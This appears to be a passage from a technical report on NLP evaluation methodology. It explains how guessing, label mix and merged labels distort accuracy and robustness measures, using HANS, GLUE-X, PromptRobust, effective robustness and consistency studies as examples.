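Plain accuracy is the better score if the test has the same label mix as the data the model will be used on, and both kinds of error are about equally serious. Suppose a tool checks whether claims in a summary follow from the source, and 80% of them do. The model in the table (80% of entailed items right, 40% of the others) would score 72%. A second model that gets 50% of entailed items and 80% of the others right has a higher informedness, 0.30 against 0.20, but would score only 56%. It would be more accurate than the first only if fewer than 57%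 of the claims were entailed.

Always answering "entailment" would score 80%, though, without catching any unsupported claims. If a missed unsupported claim counts five times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error total per 100 claims is 76 for the first model, 60 for the rival and 100 for the constant guesser. So the rival is the best choice, despite having the lowest accuracy of the three.

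An evaluator can use a balanced test set to estimate accuracy on deployment data with a different mix of labels. The evaluator measures the TPR and TNR on the test set, then puts them into the accuracy formula with the expected share of entailed items. The estimate is reliable only if the test items with each label resemble those in the deployment data.

### HANS, where 50% can hide one repeated answer

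Even a balanced test needs separate scores for each label. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a two-way test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed to catch models that rely on three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
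| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails every complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

These shortcuts usually work on ordinary data. In the MultiNLI (MNLI) training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 items that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261 contradicting items, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the shortcut and handle these items with a separate rule about negation.

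For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. They used only verbs that occur in the relevant grammatical patterns at least 50 times in MNLI's training set.

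They then tested four models trained on MNLI. One ignored word order, one read words in sequence, one used the grammatical structure of the sentence, and the fourth was BERT. All of them scored well on MNLI and were right on nearly all the entailed HANS items, but most scored below 10% on the non-entailed items. The models answered "entailment" almost every time, whereas random guessing would get about half of each kind right. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, because a model with scores of 100% and 5% would average 52.5%, which is close to chance.

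Every HANS item triggers the lexical overlap shortcut, so a model that always follows the shortcut answers "entailment" on all of them. Its informedness on HANS is 0, the same as a guesser's, and only its results on other data show that it is following a rule. The models tested on HANS scored above the roughly one third that a constant answer would get on MNLI's three labels, so they were not constant guessers in general.

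The averages also don't show differences between templates. BERT was right on 39% of the non-entailed items in which the hypothesis rearranges nouns joined by "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In sentences with a clause introduced by "if" or a similar word, it recognised 49% of the time that this clause is not entailed, but it never recognised that the main clause is not entailed either.

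HANS also shows that the label mix can change within one type of item in ways that the overall mix doesn't reveal. Chen and colleagues found that 1.7% of SNLI items whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise are non-entailed, compared with 50% of such items in HANS. They tried to predict eight models' accuracy on HANS from labelled SNLI items, plus 1% of HANS, by giving more weight to items that resemble those in HANS. When they weighted by word overlap alone, their predictions were wrong by 16.9 points on average. Adding rough signs of non-entailment, such as negation and word order, reduced the error to 11.8 points, and adding information about sentence structure and the models' uncertainty reduced it to 5.9.

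### What a score far below 50% means

A score of 10% on a large balanced test can't come from guessing, which would score about 50%. The model's answers depend on the texts, but they are usually the opposite of the correct label. Reversing them all would raise the score to 90% and the informedness from −0.8 to 0.8, so the original answers carry as much information about the labels as those of a model that scores 90%.

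This argument does not apply to a set with only one correct label, such as HANS's non-entailed items. McCoy and colleagues give 50% as the chance level for each part of the test, but that assumes guessing with a fair coin. A guesser that answers "entailment" on 95% of items would score 5% on the non-entailed part and 95% on the entailed part. A very low score on one label therefore shows that the model isn't tossing a fair coin, but doesn't show whether it is following a rule or repeating an answer. On an unbalanced test, always giving the rarer label also scores below 50%, so a moderately low score there is ambiguous too.

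Once an evaluator has ruled out guessing, the score may have a mundane explanation, such as reversed label codes, unusable output or, as on WNLI's development set, memorised training items. The way items were selected can also make a cue point to the wrong label.

Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) give an example of such selection in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*. They trained a model on MNLI using only the words that the premise and the hypothesis share, and it scored 56.3% on the three-label development data. They then kept only the items that this kind of model gets wrong. Its average score on those was 9.4%, far below the 33% expected from guessing, but the selection almost entirely explains this low score. The score of a model trained on the full texts is more informative. It fell from 86.4% to 79.7% on the selected items, so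 the model had learned much more than the overlap cue.

On SNLI, by contrast, hypothesis-only models based on BERT scored 70.8% on the whole test and 32.1% on the items that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The second score is about what guessing would produce, but it doesn't prove that the models were guessing on each item. Clues that help on some items and mislead on others can also produce an average near chance.

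### Equal MNLI scores, unequal HANS scores

A high score on the original test may be weak evidence of which rule a model has learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training items and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items on average.

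On HANS, results were fairly consistent in five of the six parts. In the sixth, which contains non-entailed items with lexical overlap, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and on its subject-object swaps it ranged from 0% to 66%. Sampling error can't explain such differences, since the part has 5,000 items, including 1,000 swaps.

Scores on the entailed items with lexical overlap suggest that a higher score on non-entailed items doesn't just come from answering "not entailment" more often. In four of the five templates for these entailed items, the average score was 98% or more and varied little between runs, while in the fifth it ranged from 72% to 92%. A model that gets about 96% of the entailed items right would have an informedness on lexical overlap of about 0.01 if it got 5% of the non-entailed items right, and about 0.51 if it got 55% right. So some runs hardly used word order and others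 used it on many items, although their MNLI scores were almost the same.

This is a reason to test several training runs before concluding that one type of model is more robust than another. The size of HANS doesn't prevent the problem, because its 30,000 items come from only 30 templates. Fine-tuned models can also do better than any of these runs. Asael and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which one model scored 80.7% on all the lexical overlap items, 55.5% on subsequence and 66.3% on constituent. A hypothesis-only model scored between 48.2% and 50.4%, so the hypotheses alone are of little help in predicting the labels.

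### Answer bias in a prompted model

A prompt can change how often a language model gives each answer. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021, strongly favored one of the two answers on HANS when its prompt contained no worked examples. It also gave, on average, only 70% of its probability to the two allowed answers, "True" and "False". Two worked examples raised this to 100%, so part of the improvement with examples came from learning the answer format.

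The model also predicted "not entailment" more often when more of the worked examples were non-entailed. With two examples, accuracy was 70.2%, and it rose to 73% when both were entailed, which suggests that the model had been answering "not entailment" too often. Using more examples and moving the decision threshold raised accuracy to 78.6% without further training.

Such a correction can reveal real ability, as in the AUC example above, but it doesn't improve the model's ranking of the items. The correction also relies on knowing the label mix. For their detailed results, the developers gave the model 32 worked examples and shifted its average prediction to counteract its bias. Averaging the published scores for the 30 templates gives about 75% on entailed items and 76% on the others, so the model answered "entailment" on 49% of all items. If 80% of the items had been entailed, pushing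 the answers towards an even split could have lowered accuracy.

The even split overall still hides biases within each part of the test:

| Part of HANS | Entailed items right | Other items right | Share of "entailment" answers | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% | 33% | 0.61 |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% | 62% | 0.45 |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% | 53% | 0.46 |

On lexical overlap, the model had the opposite bias to the 2019 models, rejecting too many entailed hypotheses. It scored 97.5% on the subject-object swaps that BERT had failed completely, but only 26% on items such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which doesn't entail "The managers heard the secretary".

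### Merging three labels into two

Evaluators often use a three-label model on a two-label test by treating both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailment". This changes the label balance and the guessing level. If the three labels are equally common, two thirds of the items become "not entailment". The accuracy of a guesser that picks each of the three answers equally often rises from 33.3% to 55.6%, and that of one that always answers "neutral" rises from 33.3% to 66.7%. On HANS, where half the items are entailed, both would score 50%. Their drops of 5.6 and 16.7 points from merged MNLI to HANS come only from the change in label balance, since neither guesser uses the text.

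There are two common ways to merge a model's three labels into two. Suppose the model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.40, "neutral" 0.35 and "contradiction" 0.25. McCoy and colleagues took the most likely of the three labels and then merged, which gives "entailment". Zhang and colleagues first added the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction", which gives "not entailment" with a probability of 0.60. The second method never gives more "entailment" answers than the first. If every combination of probabilities were equally likely, a model would answer "entailment" 33% of the time with the first method and 25% with the second.

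McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the methods on HANS, because their models almost always gave one label more than half the probability. Merging the labels before training gave similar results. A less confident model could be more sensitive to the choice of method, so evaluators should report which one they used.

Merging can also make a model look more robust. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of eight public models on SNLI and MNLI with both three and two labels:

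| Model | Three labels, SNLI to MNLI | Two labels, SNLI to MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SNLI | 89.5% to 73.9% | 93.1% to 83.8% |
| DeBERTa | 90.7% to 88.2% | 93.7% to 92.9% |
| ALBERT trained on MNLI | 72.3% to 80.1% | 84.6% to 88.2% |

Across the same eight models and the same items, the average absolute difference between the two datasets was 6.2 points with three labels and 3.0 with two. Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" removes every confusion between them, which may be what the user wants, but it also narrows the range of scores above the guessing level. For BERT, the loss shrinks from 15.6 points to 9.3. If guessing scores 33.3% with three labels and 55.6% with two, BERT's share of the range between guessing and a perfect score falls from 84% to 61% with three labels and from 84% to 64% with two, so the two losses are nearly equal on this measure.

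### An experiment with a changing label mix

In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) directly tested what happens when the label mix varies. They used question answering instead of entailment, with passages from SQuAD 2.0, in which some questions have no answer. They divided the data into six subject areas, such as history and science, then trained each model on one area and tested it on the others. In the main experiment, 20% of the questions in every area had no answer. In a second experiment, each area kept its original share of unanswerable questions, which ranged from 5% to 40%.

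For each pair of areas, they calculated two drops in F1. The source drop compares a model's score on the new area with its score on the area it was trained on. The target drop compares the same new-area score with that of a model trained on the new area. The table shows both drops, in points, for two of the seven models.

| | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
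| RoBERTa (large), equal shares | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| RoBERTa (large), varying shares | 0.5 | 13.7 | 10.6 |
| DeBERTa (large), equal shares | 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| DeBERTa (large), varying shares | 0.8 | 17.7 | 15.8 |

The average drop stayed close to zero for all seven models, but the worst target drop grew for every model and the worst source drop grew for six. Calderon and colleagues explain that questions without an answer tend to be harder, so a model loses points when it moves to an area with many of them and gains points when it moves the other way. The average includes moves in both directions, which largely cancel out. The same would happen to the guesser that answers "entailment" 70% of the time, which gains 12 points when it moves from 50% to 80% entailed items and loses 12 on the way back.

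The label mix may explain only part of the effect. Changing the share of unanswerable questions also changes how hard each area is and what the models learn in training, and the experiment does not separate these causes. Testing the same trained models on versions of one area resampled to have different label mixes would separate them.

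## Why a guessing model looks robust

Even when the label mix stays the same, a model that guesses on most items loses very little accuracy under a distribution shift, because it has little accuracy above chance to lose.

### The most a model can lose

As before, a model that solves a share *k* of the items and is right on the rest at a rate *g*, its guessing level, has an accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. If a shift lowers *k* to *k*′ and *g* stays the same, accuracy falls by

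(*k* − *k*′)(1 − *g*)

On a balanced two-way test, a model that stops solving 20% of the items loses only 10 points, because it still gets half of them right by guessing. The loss is largest when the model solves nothing on the shifted set. It then equals the clean accuracy minus the guessing level, or *k*(1 − *g*), where *k* is the share of clean items the model solves and *g* is the guessing level. A model that starts at 92% can lose at most 42 points, while one that starts at 53% can lose at most three.

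Here *k* is the above-chance share from earlier, (accuracy − *g*)/(1 − *g*), and the ratio of *k*′ to *k* is the above-chance share kept:

(shifted accuracy − *g*)/(clean accuracy − *g*)

If the label mix changes, the evaluator should use a different *g* for each set and calculate each set's above-chance share before dividing. The table applies these formulas to the two models from the start of the report, with *g* at 50%.

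| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 53% |
| Shifted accuracy | 80% | 52% |
| Absolute drop | 12 points | 1 point |
| Relative drop | 13% | 2% |
| Above-chance share, clean | 84% | 6% |
| Above-chance share, shifted | 60% | 4% |
| Above-chance share kept | 71% | 67% |
| 95% interval for the share kept | 69% to 74% | 22% to 144% |

B's large lead on the first two measures of robustness disappears on the third. B's interval in the last row is so wide that B may have lost most of its small ability or none of it, so we can't conclude that B is nearly as robust as A. The intervals come from Fieller's method, which is designed for ratios, and assume two separate sets of 5,463 items, the size of QNLI's development set. With 1,000 items in each set, B's clean score would not differ significantly from 50%, and the interval for B's ratio would have no upper limit.

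The limit on losses assumes that the shift doesn't cause systematic errors, in which the model follows a misleading cue to the wrong label. If this happens on a share *w* of the items in a balanced test, shifted accuracy is ½ + (*k*′ − *w*)/2. A model that solves half the items and is misled on a fifth of them scores 65%, the same as a model that solves 30% and is never misled. If *w* is larger than *k*′, accuracy falls below 50%, as it did on WNLI's development set. Systematic errors can therefore lower a strong model's score but not a guesser's.

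A guessing model can lose points if the test makers select items against it. If they keep only the items the model got wrong, and the model always gives the same answer to the same text, it will score zero on those items even if it was guessing.

### What guessers score on each measure

Some robustness measures compare two accuracies, while others follow each item from its original version to its altered one. The table shows the expected scores of the two simplest guessers. These scores hold if the labels are balanced, the alteration doesn't change the correct label, and the coin guesser tosses again for each new text.

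| Measure | Formula | Constant guesser | Coin guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | clean accuracy − shifted accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Relative drop | absolute drop/clean accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | items right before and wrong after/items right before | 0% | 50% |
| Retention of clean successes | items right both times/items right before | 100% | 50% |
| Answer consistency | items with the same answer both times/all items | 100% | 50% |
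| Above-chance share kept | (shifted accuracy − *g*)/(clean accuracy − *g*) | undefined | undefined |

A constant guesser gets a perfect score on the first five measures. The coin guesser is perfect only on the first two, because the items it newly gets wrong and newly gets right cancel out in its accuracy. On the last measure, both guessers have an expected score of 0/0, which is appropriate because a model without ability has none to keep or lose. In a real run, a coin guesser's clean score will be slightly above or below 50%, so the formula will return an arbitrary number.

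Relative drop, which divides the loss in accuracy by clean accuracy, would correct for a low starting point only if guessing scored zero. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced test, so a model that makes no systematic errors can have a relative drop of at most 46% if it starts at 92%, and at most 6% if it starts at 53%. If an evaluator counts any relative drop below 10% as robust, every such model with a clean accuracy below about 55.5% passes automatically.

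Attack success rates can make a model look less or more robust than it is. Suppose a model solves 500 of 1,000 items and guesses at random on the rest, so that it gets 750 right. A harmless rewording leaves its answers to the 500 solved items unchanged but makes it guess again on the others. About 125 of its 250 correct guesses become wrong, for an attack success rate of 17%, even though the model has lost no ability. A model that solves the same items and answers "entailment" on the rest loses no ability either, but its attack success rate is 0%.

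The problem is worse if the attacker may try several alterations of each item and needs only one to work. At least one of *m* independent tries succeeds against a coin guesser with probability 1 − 0.5^*m*, which is 99.9% for ten tries, while no number of tries succeeds against a constant guesser. A real model can behave like a coin guesser even if it always gives the same answer to the same text, because its answer may depend on irrelevant details of the wording. Each rewording then acts as a new coin toss, even though running the original items twice would show no changes.

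Shifted accuracy is harder to misread than any of these, although it is not a measure of robustness. A's 80% is clearly better than B's 52% for someone choosing a model for the shifted data.

### When a shift pushes scores down to chance

A strong model's score can also fall so close to the guessing level that different shifts become hard to compare. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) altered English text in controlled ways to test which differences between languages make it hard to reuse a trained model. Some alterations changed the word order. Others disrupted the vocabulary by shuffling the learned vectors that represent words or replacing them with random ones, sometimes with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into words and parts of words). RoBERTa was then trained on the altered versions of the GLUE tasks, so the scores show how well it could learn each task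 from altered text, not how well a model already trained on the task performs on a new test set.

The table shows accuracy on QNLI and on MNLI, which has three labels and a guessing level of about 35%.

| Vocabulary change | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 88% |
| Tokens swapped | 60% | 34% |
| Words swapped | 54% | 50% |
| Random word vectors | 54% | 53% |
| Random word vectors, BERT tokenizer | 55% | 54% |
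| Random word vectors, ALBERT tokenizer | 52% | 53% |

Each score is an average of three training runs, with standard deviations on QNLI of 1 to 4 points. The last four QNLI scores are too close to each other, and to 50%, to show which change did the most damage. Swapping tokens seems to have done the least damage on QNLI, where the model scored 60%, but it did the most on MNLI, where it left the model at the guessing level. Neither test alone is enough to rank the five changes.

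Further pre-training on 15 million tokens of altered text raised all five QNLI scores to 82% or 83%. At that level, similar scores are much better evidence that the changes do similar damage, because each score could have been higher or lower. Word order mattered far less, as RoBERTa scored 88% on QNLI with the words in random order and no extra pre-training.

The same data show what happens when relative drops from different tests are put side by side. These are the results for random word vectors with ALBERT's tokenizer:

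| Test | Original score | Score after the change | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 0.58 | 0.00 | 100% |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 93% | 52% | 44% |
| RTE (accuracy) | 65% | 53% | 18% |
| WNLI (accuracy) | 56% | 58% | −4% |

On the first three tests, the changes left the model with almost no advantage over guessing. Relative drop reflects this accurately only for CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, because a guesser's expected Matthews correlation is zero. On RTE, the drop is small because the original score was only about 12 points above the majority-class baseline. On WNLI, the model had no advantage to lose. Its score was between 55% and 58% under every change to vocabulary or word order, close to the 56% that several early baseline systems shared. Wu and colleagues base their main conclusions on averages over the GLUE tasks, so including WNLI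 makes every change look slightly less harmful. This doesn't undermine those conclusions, because the other tasks clearly show that vocabulary changes do more damage than changes in word order.

### QNLI models on news articles

Chance accuracy matters less when every model scores far above it, but it can still change a ranking. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models on the GLUE tasks and tested them on data from other sources. For QNLI, they converted NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, into 119,525 question-sentence pairs. The table shows five of the models, and its last column assumes that half of the NewsQA pairs are entailed.

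| Model | QNLI | NewsQA | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Above-chance share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 94.3% | 81.7% | 12.6 points | 13.4% | 71.5% |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.7% | 80.4% | 13.2 points | 14.1% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.5% | 79.7% | 13.8 points | 14.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-2 | 88.8% | 76.4% | 12.4 points | 13.9% | 68.1% |
| DistilBERT | 89.3% | 74.3% | 15.0 points | 16.8% | 61.8% |

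GPT-2, the smallest of the three GPT-2 models tested, has the smallest absolute drop of all 19 models and the third-smallest relative drop, but it ranks 11th by the share of its above-chance score that it keeps. Sampling error on QNLI's development set alone makes this share uncertain by about ±1.5 points, so the exact order in the middle of the list means little, but GPT-2 clearly does not belong at the top.

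The drops may also come more from the new data than from the models. Human annotators scored 81.1% on a sample of the NewsQA pairs, slightly below T5-large. Some pairs are probably ambiguous or mislabeled, in which case no model could be expected to score close to 100%. The above-chance share kept corrects for the chance level but not for this lower maximum score, so the 71.5% for T5-large does not show that it lost more than a quarter of its ability.

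Yang and colleagues rank the models' robustness by the average relative drop over eight tasks, which have different guessing levels. In the 2022 version of *GLUE-X*, which did not yet have a shifted set for QNLI, GPT-2 ranked seventh and T5-large ninth, even though T5-large had the higher average on both the original data (86.7% against 77.9%) and the new data (63.9% against 57.7%). In the 2023 version, which used different test sets, T5-large ranked second and GPT-2 last, so the ranking depends heavily on which tests go into the average.

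### Relative drop when clean scores are below chance

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, used relative drop for language models that receive the task as a written instruction. They altered the instruction with typos, synonyms, irrelevant additions or rephrasing, and left the test items unchanged. Their performance drop rate is

1 − (score with the altered prompt/score with the original prompt)

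The drop rate was chosen because absolute drops are hard to compare when models and datasets start from very different scores. Losing 10 points means something different at 90% than at 20%. But on a two-way test, any relative drop can make a model look robust when its clean score was already close to chance. Flan-T5-large averaged 85.1% on QNLI and 62.3% on WNLI with clean prompts, and its average drop rates were 0.33 and 0.13, so it looks much more stable on WNLI. Applying those rates to the clean averages gives scores of about 57% and 54% after the attack, which are both close to guessing. These figures are rough because the attacks used only the best of the clean prompts.

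Before running the attacks, Zhu and colleagues excluded three models that did badly with clean prompts: Dolly-6B, Cerebras-GPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B. These scored between 0% and 4.2% on QNLI. Excluding them was sensible, since the drop rate is undefined for a model that scores zero. But the researchers kept Vicuna-13B (27.8%) and Llama-2-13B (14.9%), which both scored well below the 50% or so that a model would get by always giving the same valid answer.

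Scores that far below 50% probably come from replies that the scoring script couldn't parse as either label. The drop rates of these two models on QNLI, 0.87 for Vicuna and 0.51 for Llama-2, are therefore not comparable with those of models that gave valid answers. They may mainly show how often an altered prompt made the replies even harder to parse. Because their scores can fall to 0%, these models can have much larger relative drops than a model that guesses in the right format, which makes them look extremely fragile and the guessing model look robust.

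Small clean scores also make the rate unstable. In the study, prompts altered to fool Flan-T5-large were also tested on Vicuna, and one type of attack produced an average drop rate of −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, this means the attack raised Vicuna's score by 139% on average. A model with a clean score of 80% can't have a rate below −0.25, because its score can't exceed 100%.

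A better rule is to decide separately for each task whether to report a drop rate. Llama-2 scored 90.3% on sentiment classification with clean prompts, so its drop rate there is meaningful. For QNLI, the study could have listed Llama-2's clean score and left the drop rate blank.

### Effective robustness

Accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so a high shifted score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unusually robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two by asking whether a model does better on the shifted set than its clean accuracy would predict. They tested 204 models trained to recognise objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. For the 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness, they fitted a trend that predicts shifted accuracy from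 clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is

shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts

In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted data and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly better after the shift, but it started 10 points higher, so most trends would predict a larger lead. Under such a trend, the first model would have the higher effective robustness.

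They fit the trend after converting each accuracy to its logit, the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. The logit is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Using logits tends to bring the relationship between the two accuracies closer to a straight line. The method works well for ImageNet, where models choose between 1,000 categories and guessing scores almost nothing. On one shifted set, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test, the line explained nearly all the variation between standard models.

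On a two-way test, the same method can reward guessing. Suppose a group of strong models follows the trend

logit(*y*) = 0.9 logit(*x*) − 0.8

where *x* is clean accuracy and *y* is shifted accuracy. At *x* = 50%, the logit is 0, so the trend predicts a logit of −0.8, or an accuracy of 31%. A guesser that scores 50% on both sets therefore gets an effective robustness of 19 points.

| | Clean accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
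|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Model B | 53% | 33% | 52% | 19 points |
| Guesser | 50% | 31% | 50% | 19 points |

The line fits the strong models, but it predicts a shifted accuracy below 50% for every model with a clean accuracy below about 71%. Models that merely lose ability can't fall below 50%. Adding weak models to the fit would not solve the problem, because no straight line can match a relationship that bends as it approaches 50%.

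Taori and colleagues found such a bend in their data. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 on the original test scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while the scores of stronger models rose steeply with clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines, one on each side of ResNet-50's accuracy.

They also recommend a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change a method makes to a model's accuracy on the shifted data. If a training method turned model A into model B, effective robustness would rise by 19 points, but relative robustness would be −28 points because shifted accuracy would fall from 80% to 52%. A method is useful only if both measures are positive. Models trained to resist small adversarial changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test made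 from video frames, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points. These models were not guessing, so a method can raise effective robustness while lowering shifted accuracy even without guessing.

### Correcting the trend or excluding weak models

One remedy is to fit the trend to above-chance shares instead of accuracies. The simplest version is a straight line through zero, which predicts that a model with no ability on the clean set has none on the shifted set. A line through model A, whose above-chance share falls from 84% to 60%, has a slope of 0.714. For model B, which has a clean share of 6%, the line predicts a shifted share of 4.3%, or an accuracy of 52.1%. B's actual accuracy was 52%, so its effective robustness is −0.1 points instead of 19, and the guesser's is exactly zero.

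The line through zero is an assumption, and evaluators should check it against a plot of the models. If the points follow a curve, evaluators can convert the above-chance shares to logits before fitting the line. But the logit exists only for shares between 0 and 1, and about half of all models that guess by coin flip will score below 50% and have a negative share. Evaluators would have to leave those models out of the fit.

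The other remedy is to exclude models near chance from any ranking of robustness. Requiring only that accuracy be significantly above chance is too weak. With 5,463 items, Model B's 53% is significantly above 50%, yet the interval for its share kept runs from 22% to 144%. A better cutoff is the clean accuracy needed to estimate the share kept with a chosen precision.

If a model keeps about 70% of its above-chance accuracy and both sets have 5,463 items, an interval of 10 points either side requires a clean accuracy of about 66%. With RTE's 277 items in each set, even model A, which starts at 92%, would have an interval of about 12 points either side. Ranking similar models by share kept is unlikely to be reliable on a set that small. These calculations treat the two sets as independent. If the shifted items are altered versions of the clean ones, resampling the pairs gives a more accurate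 and often narrower interval.

Excluding weak models from the ranking hides any difference in how a shift affects weak and strong models. The results should therefore still include the excluded models' accuracies before and after the shift. The evaluator also has to set the exclusion threshold before seeing the shifted scores, to avoid the temptation to exclude models that don't fit a trend.

Both remedies are better than using raw accuracies, and they work well together. Excluding weak models prevents meaningless ratios, and rescaling makes the remaining models comparable, as GPT-2 on NewsQA shows.

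### Chance levels for consistency

Three studies from 2026 compare consistency with a chance level, but they define chance differently. Only one of the definitions would expose a model that always gives the same answer.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on each question in 24 ways. The tests varied the wording, the number of worked examples, the amount of random noise in the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, they scored 95% to 97% and were robust on 81% to 94% of the questions.

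For comparison, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how often 24 answers would agree if each were independently right at the model's accuracy rate. At 97% accuracy, all 24 would be right 0.97²⁴ = 48% of the time. For the models on IMDB, this baseline was between 33% and 54%, and the models were much more consistent than that. Across all six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. The researchers conclude that robustness mostly comes with mastery of a task and may need less separate attention.

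The comparison is useful for strong models, but it doesn't detect guessing. On a balanced two-way test, a constant guesser has an accuracy of 50%, which gives a baseline of practically zero. Its consistency is 100%, so it would beat the baseline by more than any of the tested models did. A model that is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest would also beat the baseline easily. The independence assumption gives it a baseline of 8%, but its consistency on a two-way test is 100%. Beating the baseline therefore shows that the 24 answers to a question are related, as expected, but not that the model understands the question.

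Their reanalysis of ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, contains a striking example of consistent failure. ToRR's robustness score is high if a model's score on each question varies little between versions. On FinQA, a set of financial calculations, the highest robustness score belongs to the least accurate model:

| Model | Accuracy on FinQA | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 0.59 |
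| GPT-4o | 40% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 0.47 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28% | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.63 |

A model's results don't vary on a question it always gets wrong, so as accuracy declines, measured robustness first falls and then rises again. These models are old, but the same would happen with any model on a test that is too hard for it. Guessing has little effect on FinQA results because the answers are calculations that a model is unlikely to get right by luck. On a two-way test, where chance accuracy is 50%, constant answers make a model look robust when it isn't.

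In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. They rescaled the agreement rate so that 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, which they fixed at one half for tests with two answers. A coin guesser would score 0 on average, but a model that approves everything would score 1 whenever the consistent answer is "yes". Including tests where the consistent answer is "no" corrects for this, and they appear to do so by also asking for invalid examples. Mistral Large scored 0.64 on valid examples and −0.44 on invalid ones, which correspond to agreement rates of 82% and 28%. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. A tendency to call everything valid would produce it, though other explanations are possible.

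They also found that, in a medical test based on mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. This association doesn't prove that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to use consistency as a substitute for accuracy.

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, measured the chance level from the data. They studied whether models that use tools, such as a translator or a calculator, take the same steps when the language of a task changes. They compared the sequences of tool calls and divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language. When set to choose the most likely output at each step, four of the larger models kept 71% to 73% of their agreement across languages.

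The 71% to 73% overstates robustness, because traces from unrelated tasks also agreed more than half the time. This happened because there were only five tools and many traces were short. Correcting for it reduced the figure to about 15%. The averages for the four models show how such a large drop is possible. Agreement was 0.837 within a language and 0.606 between languages, a ratio of 72%. If unrelated traces had an agreement of 0.56, subtracting it from both numbers would leave 0.277 and 0.046, a ratio of 17%. This is the same calculation as the above-chance share kept, with agreement in place of accuracy.

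The correction also made one model with 8 billion parameters look worse than a model with 4 billion, when it had looked better before. The larger model had particularly short traces. On one benchmark, its agreement between languages was 0.950, but its traces for different tasks agreed almost as well, at 0.947.

Empty traces caused a more extreme error, because two empty traces count as identical. GPT-OSS-120B produced no readable trace in 76.4% of its runs and had a measured accuracy below 2%, yet it had the two highest raw consistency scores in the study. Most of the failures came from the format of its replies. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold but hardly changed its accuracy on readable replies. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unreadable replies with every headline score and leaving a model unranked if that share exceeds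 about 20%.

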